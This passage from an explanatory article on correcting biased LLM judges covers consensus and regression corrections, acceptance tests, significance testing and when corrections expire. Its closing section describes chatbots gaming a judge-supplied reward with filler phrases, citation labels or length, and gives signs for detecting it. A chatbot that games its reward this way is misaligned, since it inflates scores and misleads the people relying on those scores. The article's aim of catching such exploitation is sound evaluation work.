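On the new prompts, the standard deviation between judges' ratings fell by 63%, from 194 to 71 points. The average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. That is a substantial gain for a method that uses no human labels, though the correlations are based on only ten chatbots.

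The plain average of the ten judges' uncorrected ratings did better, correlating at 0.89 with the human ratings. For a developer who already has verdicts from all ten, averaging them is therefore the better choice. UDA is more useful to someone who trains the correction once and then wants better ratings from a single judge.

Agreement between judges is also a poor measure of success. Zhang and colleagues found what they call a "false consensus" when they removed the information about the judge's own answer. The spread between judges shrank further, to 66 points, but the correlation with human ratings fell to 0.51, below the 0.65 that the judges had without any correction.

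UDA mainly targets self-preference, which averaging across judges can partly offset because some judges favor their own answers and others underrate them. On the Arena-Hard prompts, GPT-4o underrated its own answers by 38% while GLM-4-Flash overrated its own by 90%. The tests don't measure length or markdown preference. Zhang and colleagues warn that if most judges prefer wordy answers, the consensus will include that preference and UDA might reinforce it.

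Their theoretical argument shows how. In a simplified version of the method, each judge moves part of the way toward the average:

new bias = α × old bias + (1 − α) × average bias

They prove that the total bias, ignoring signs, can't increase. If α is 0.5, Soumik's five scores would change as follows:

| Judge | Length before | Length after | Style before | Style after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.31 | +0.40 | +0.47 |
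| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.29 | +0.76 | +0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.21 | +0.72 | +0.63 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.07 | +0.10 | +0.32 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.03 | +0.68 | +0.61 |
| Total, ignoring signs | 1.24 | 0.92 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

Total length bias falls by about a quarter because some scores had opposite signs. Total style bias doesn't fall. The correction only moves it from the most biased judges to the least biased ones, and GPT-4o's preference for markdown triples. The proof still holds because the total hasn't increased, but it doesn't guarantee a reduction when every judge is biased in the same direction.

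Human labels can reveal a bias that judges share and their consensus hides. In *Beyond Consensus*, majority voting did little to correct overly lenient judges, but fitting a regression to five human-labeled datasets reduced the largest error in a model's estimated quality to 1.2%. That was half the error of the best 14-model ensemble, according to AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, a project page from the National University of Singapore. The same approach could correct a preference for markdown if people labeled pairs of responses that differ in formatting, but the project didn't test that.

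## Choosing a correction and checking that it worked

Which correction to use depends mostly on what the developer can access: the prompt, the judge's probabilities, its past verdicts, human labels or its weights. With any method, the corrected judge has to pass a test on comparisons that were not used to fit the correction.

### Matching the method to the available access

| The developer has | Methods to try | Main weakness |
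|---|---|---|
| Only a prompt | Explicit rules, reasons first, both orders with averaged scores, a bias warning or self-review, prompt subtraction, a panel | Unreliable or untested for length |
| Token probabilities | Probability-weighted scores, CalibraEval, base-model subtraction if the base model is public | The first two don't target length or style |
| Past verdicts | Regression on length and formatting | Assumes that longer answers are no better |
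| Up to a few hundred human labels | Simple recalibration, choosing how much to subtract, checking whether a regression helps | Too few to correct many groups |
| Thousands of human labels | Multicalibration with named length and style groups | Keeps any preference in the labels |
| The judge's weights | Contrastive training | Can teach the opposite bias |

To reduce style bias without access to the judge, Soumik recommends putting both answers into the same format before judging, for example by removing markdown. But this can remove something useful, such as a table or a code block.

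Methods that act at different stages can be combined. The developer should settle the prompt first, fit any regression or calibration to verdicts from that prompt, and refit it whenever the prompt changes. In a panel, it makes sense to correct each judge before combining the verdicts, and to compare the panel with its best member, which matched or beat the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Adding a fixed length penalty after a regression is a mistake, because the regression has already removed the length effect.

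Past verdicts are the cheapest basis for a correction, but they can't show how much of a judge's preference for long answers is bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove this for a model in which each answer has its own quality and the judge responds to

apparent quality = quality + c × length

where c is the judge's length preference. An answer with quality 3 and length 2 has an apparent quality of 5 if c is 1. An answer with quality 5 and the same length has an apparent quality of 5 if c is 0. Both explanations predict the same verdicts, however many the developer collects. Software will still report a value for c, but that value comes from a built-in assumption that quality and length are unrelated. Leaderboard regressions avoid the exact problem because each chatbot has one strength and many answers of different lengths, but they rely on a similar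 assumption.

In Xu and colleagues' tests, the correction became harmful once the correlation between quality and length rose above a threshold, which ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setup. The correction helped on LLMBar but hurt on SummEval and on Nectar, a collection of ranked chatbot answers.

A developer can use a few trusted labels to find out which case applies. The developer ranks the labeled answers with and without the correction, and uses the correction only if it improves agreement with the labels. With at least 10 labels, this check never led to accepting a harmful correction in 6,000 trial decisions, though the true rate of such errors could be as high as 6%. The other solution is to show the judge the same content at two lengths, so that quality can't explain a difference in its judgments.

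Xu and colleagues also measured the share of the five best answers in a pool of 30 that each judge placed in its top five. The correction raised this share by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheap judges and made no real difference for frontier models. It lowered the share from 86% to 79% for a simulated judge with no bias, which is a good reason to measure a judge's bias before correcting it.

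### The acceptance test

1. Separate the data. Split the human-labeled comparisons by prompt, and by chatbot if possible. Fit the correction on one part and keep the other for the final test. A developer who tries several corrections needs a third part for choosing among them.
2. Measure bias on controlled pairs, in both orders, with the human raters' signed score as the target.
3. Measure human agreement on natural pairs. These should come from the chatbots and the kinds of questions that the judge will evaluate.
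4. Check that the judge still rewards quality. Some pairs should have a longer answer that is more complete. In others, one answer should be moderately better, since a judge can pass a test of obvious mistakes and still miss smaller differences.

The developer should set the pass marks before seeing the results. A reasonable rule might require the bias score to move at least halfway toward the human score without the judge doing meaningfully worse on the other tests.

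Agreement can't replace the bias test, because it counts errors without regard to their direction. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with 85% agreement can misstate a chatbot's score by up to 15 points either way if all its errors favor the same side. In one of their simulations, a judge with only 60% accuracy ranked models almost perfectly because its errors were random.

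### An invented audit

Suppose a developer changes a judge's prompt to ask for reasons before the verdict, hoping to reduce its preference for markdown. The audit gives these results, all made up:

| Test | Human raters | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with people, 400 natural pairs | – | 62% | 68% |
| Style bias, 200 pairs | +0.10 | +0.50 | +0.52 |
| Length bias, 200 pairs | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.06 |
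| Chose the complete answer, 100 pairs | 97% | 95% | 96% |

Agreement rose by six points, but the judge's style bias is still about five times the human raters'. With 200 pairs, each bias score has a margin of error of roughly ±0.12, so the rise from +0.50 to +0.52 is too small to distinguish from chance. In Soumik's tests, Claude Sonnet 4 showed the same pattern with the combined prompt.

The developer should keep the new prompt because it improved agreement and did no visible harm, but it failed to correct the style bias. The next step is to remove the markdown from both answers and repeat the audit on new pairs. Style bias should then be close to zero, because the two versions will be nearly identical.

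If agreement on natural pairs stays near 68%, the developer can accept the judge. If it clearly drops, the formatting was probably helping readers, and a better correction would remove only the part of the judge's preference for formatting that exceeds the human one. Until one of these corrections passes, the developer shouldn't use the judge to rank chatbots that format their answers differently.

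### Significance and sample size

Both prompts judged the same 400 pairs, so the developer can compare them pair by pair:

| | New prompt right | New prompt wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt right | 226 | 22 |
| Old prompt wrong | 46 | 106 |

McNemar's test uses only the 68 pairs on which exactly one prompt was right. If the prompts were equally good, each would win about 34 of them. The test statistic is

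χ² = (|46 − 22| − 1)² / (46 + 22) = 7.8

The p-value is about 0.005, so equally good prompts would produce a split this uneven about once in 200 audits. Treating the two agreement rates as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.08, because it ignores how often the two prompts got the same pairs right.

The same formula gives 22.0 for Claude Sonnet 4 in Soumik's tests, where the combined prompt corrected 69 verdicts and spoiled 23.

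Soumik puts the smallest difference in accuracy between two prompts that 400 pairs can reliably detect at 4 to 5 percentage points, assuming that exactly one prompt is right on 40 to 50 of the pairs. If there are 45 such pairs, chance alone moves the difference between the number each prompt gets right by about the square root of 45, or 6.7 pairs. An 80% chance of a significant result requires a true difference about 2.8 times as large, or 19 pairs, which is 4.7% of 400.

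The smallest detectable difference is larger when a correction changes more verdicts. In Soumik's counts for the combined prompt on four judges, exactly one prompt was right on 64 to 92 pairs, depending on the judge. By the same calculation, the smallest detectable difference for these judges is 5.6 to 6.7 points. Detecting a two-point change would take about 2,200 pairs even under Soumik's assumption.

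A nonsignificant result therefore doesn't show that a correction is harmless. For GPT-4o, the combined prompt corrected 42 verdicts and made 39 correct ones wrong. The true change in agreement could range from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 5.

Testing many corrections raises the chance that at least one will appear to work by luck. If a developer runs 20 independent comparisons and none of the corrections works, there is still a 64% chance that at least one p-value will be below 0.05. The Holm–Bonferroni method guards against this by sorting the p-values and comparing the smallest with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first one that is too large.

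Soumik's paper reports in some places that three improvements survive this correction and in others that two do. The counts differ because of Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning first, whose p-value is the third smallest and so must be below 0.05/18, or 0.0028. That p-value was 0.0009 in a regression that pooled all the prompts, but 0.004 in McNemar's test. Developers should choose the test in advance so that they can't pick the more favorable result.

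### How many human labels a judge can save

Instead of correcting each verdict, a developer can use human labels to correct a chatbot's final score:

corrected score = judge's average on all answers + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on the labeled answers

Suppose the judge passes 82% of 10,000 answers. People also label 200 of these answers and pass 88% of them, while the judge passes 80% of the same 200. Adding the 8-point difference to the judge's overall pass rate gives a corrected score of 90%. If the 200 answers are a random sample, this estimate is right on average whatever the judge's biases, including length and style biases that nobody has measured.

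The judge's average over 10,000 answers is precise, but the correction depends on only 200 labels and has more random error. Dorner and colleagues show that even with unlimited free verdicts, the judge can multiply the value of the human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. They prove that no other unbiased method can do better, given a random sample of labels and pass-or-fail scores.

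Dorner and colleagues then prove that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 if the judge's agreement with people is at least 50% but no higher than the chatbot's true score. The factor is therefore at most two, so a developer who would otherwise need 1,000 human labels needs at least 500 even with the best method. They treat agreement and score as measures of how capable the judge and the chatbot are, so the result applies when judging an answer is about as hard as writing one.

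An example shows why a judge no better than the chatbot helps so little. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 answers are good, and the judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. In the best case for the developer, it rejects all 10 bad answers and also 10 good ones. Only half of its rejections are correct, so a person still has to check which ones are. Here ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8, so 100 human labels plus the judge are worth 180 human labels without it. The factor approaches two as the judge and the chatbot both approach perfect accuracy.

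Comparisons between two similar chatbots don't meet the condition, because each wins about half the time and the judge's agreement is usually above 50%. But the formula still applies. If the judge errs equally often in both directions, ρ is twice its agreement minus one, which makes the factor 1.96 for 85% agreement and 2.8 for 90%. An agreement of 90% is a lot to expect, since even human experts agree with one another less often.

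In practice, the factor stayed below two for all six chatbots on MT-Bench with GPT-4 as the judge. On MMLU, judges with yes-or-no verdicts exceeded two only when evaluating Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Larger savings are possible when checking an answer is easier than writing it. A judge that makes half as many errors as the chatbot could raise the limit to four.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the final score using the judge's error rates. Sensitivity is the share of good answers that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad answers that it rejects. With two categories, the correction is

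true score = (observed score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 60% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, the corrected score is 0.4 / 0.7, or 57%. The developer can still debias the judge first, since raising either rate makes the final estimate more precise. But the method assumes that the error rates measured on the labeled sample also hold for a new chatbot. A judge that favors length may pass more bad answers from a wordy chatbot, so the developer should measure the rates again for that chatbot.

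### Overcorrection and extra ties

A judge overcorrected for length scores lower on pairs where the longer answer is more complete, and it shows less length bias than human raters on padded pairs. Its accuracy on RewardBench, which favors short answers, may still rise.

A correction can also remove real distinctions by producing more ties. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied judges that favor answers with source labels and other signs of citation. They wrote five prompts, ranging from a plain request for a preference to a strict instruction to call a tie when answers differ only in such features. Under the stricter prompts, worse answers with citations never won. On pairs with a plainly wrong answer, the judges were still right at least 93% of the time.

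The damage appeared on 100 pairs in which both answers reached the right conclusion but the one with citations left out a reasoning step. Two annotators agreed in preferring the complete answer in 91 of these pairs. With the second-strictest prompt, which told the judge to put correctness first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the complete answer 71.5% of the time and called a tie in the rest. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose it only 2% of the time.

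A tie is the right verdict when two answers have the same content, and a reasonable one when people can't choose between them either. It is an error when people clearly prefer one answer. The developer should report the share of ties separately for each kind of pair. If that share rises on pairs with a known better answer, the correction is too strict, or the rule for combining verdicts from the two answer orders is turning disagreements into ties.

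Zhao and colleagues recovered nearly all of the lost verdicts by using two model calls. The first records each answer's conclusion, reasoning and any missing support, but leaves out the citations. The second compares the records. With this method, judges chose the complete answer 96.5% to 100% of the time, at five to six times the cost of a single call. The first call does part of the judging by recording missing support, and the method may work less well when the difference in quality is harder to list.

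### Corrections that expire

A correction fits a particular judge, and the provider may change that judge without notice. Soumik accessed GPT-4o and the Gemini models through general model names that can later point to a different version, so another developer might not get the same bias scores today. Recording the exact model version and prompt with every result makes these changes easier to trace.

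Small changes to a prompt can also affect results. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added general rules to a prompt that asked Qwen 2.5 7B to answer from documents and cite them. The number of answers that passed the checks fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. The model was answering questions, not judging, but a judge's prompt could have the same problem.

Commey suggests keeping 50 to 200 fixed cases and running them after every change. A set that small will catch a serious failure but not a gradual shift. With 100 pairs and Soumik's assumption about how often two prompts differ, the smallest detectable change is about 9 points. Changes to the judge itself still require the full acceptance test.

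New chatbots can make a correction outdated even if the judge stays the same. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three models as judges, each with three methods, on answers to math problems from older, weaker chatbots. All nine judges were less accurate on answers from newer, stronger chatbots, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Part of the drop may be because stronger chatbots make mistakes that are harder to spot. But training on the newer answers instead of the older ones raised accuracy on the newer answers by 0.3 to 7.6 points, so outdated training data was part of the problem.

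The judges trained on newer answers did about as well on the old ones, which suggests that developers can update a judge without losing much accuracy. Most judges were also less accurate on problems not in their training data, by up to 10.2 points. These tests measured correctness, so they don't show how quickly a correction for length or style goes out of date.

### Chatbots trained against a corrected judge

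When a corrected judge supplies the reward for training, the chatbot can still raise its reward by exploiting any bias the correction missed. In Xu and colleagues' tests, judges marked down obvious filler. But between two answers of equal quality, GPT-4o mini always chose the one with authoritative-sounding phrases that added no content. A developer who tested only obvious filler would conclude that this judge had no length bias.

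A length correction may also miss a judge's preference for citations. In one set of pairs with the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the version with citations 85.8% of the time, and Zhao and colleagues found that added length did not explain the effect. A chatbot could therefore raise its reward by adding source labels, even if the judge ignored length.

Neither study trained a chatbot against its judges, so their results show only what a chatbot could exploit. The training experiments by Huang and colleagues come closer to showing actual exploitation, since Gemma's answers still grew longer with length-corrected rewards, but the experiments can't show whether the added length was useful.

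One warning sign is that the reward keeps rising while human ratings of the same answers stay flat. Another is that some feature, such as headings, source labels or confident phrases, becomes steadily more common. To catch both, the developer can have people rate a sample of answers from each stage of training and keep those ratings out of the reward. If a feature has become more common, the developer can remove it from some of the new answers, have the judge compare each original with its edited version, and add these pairs to the acceptance test.
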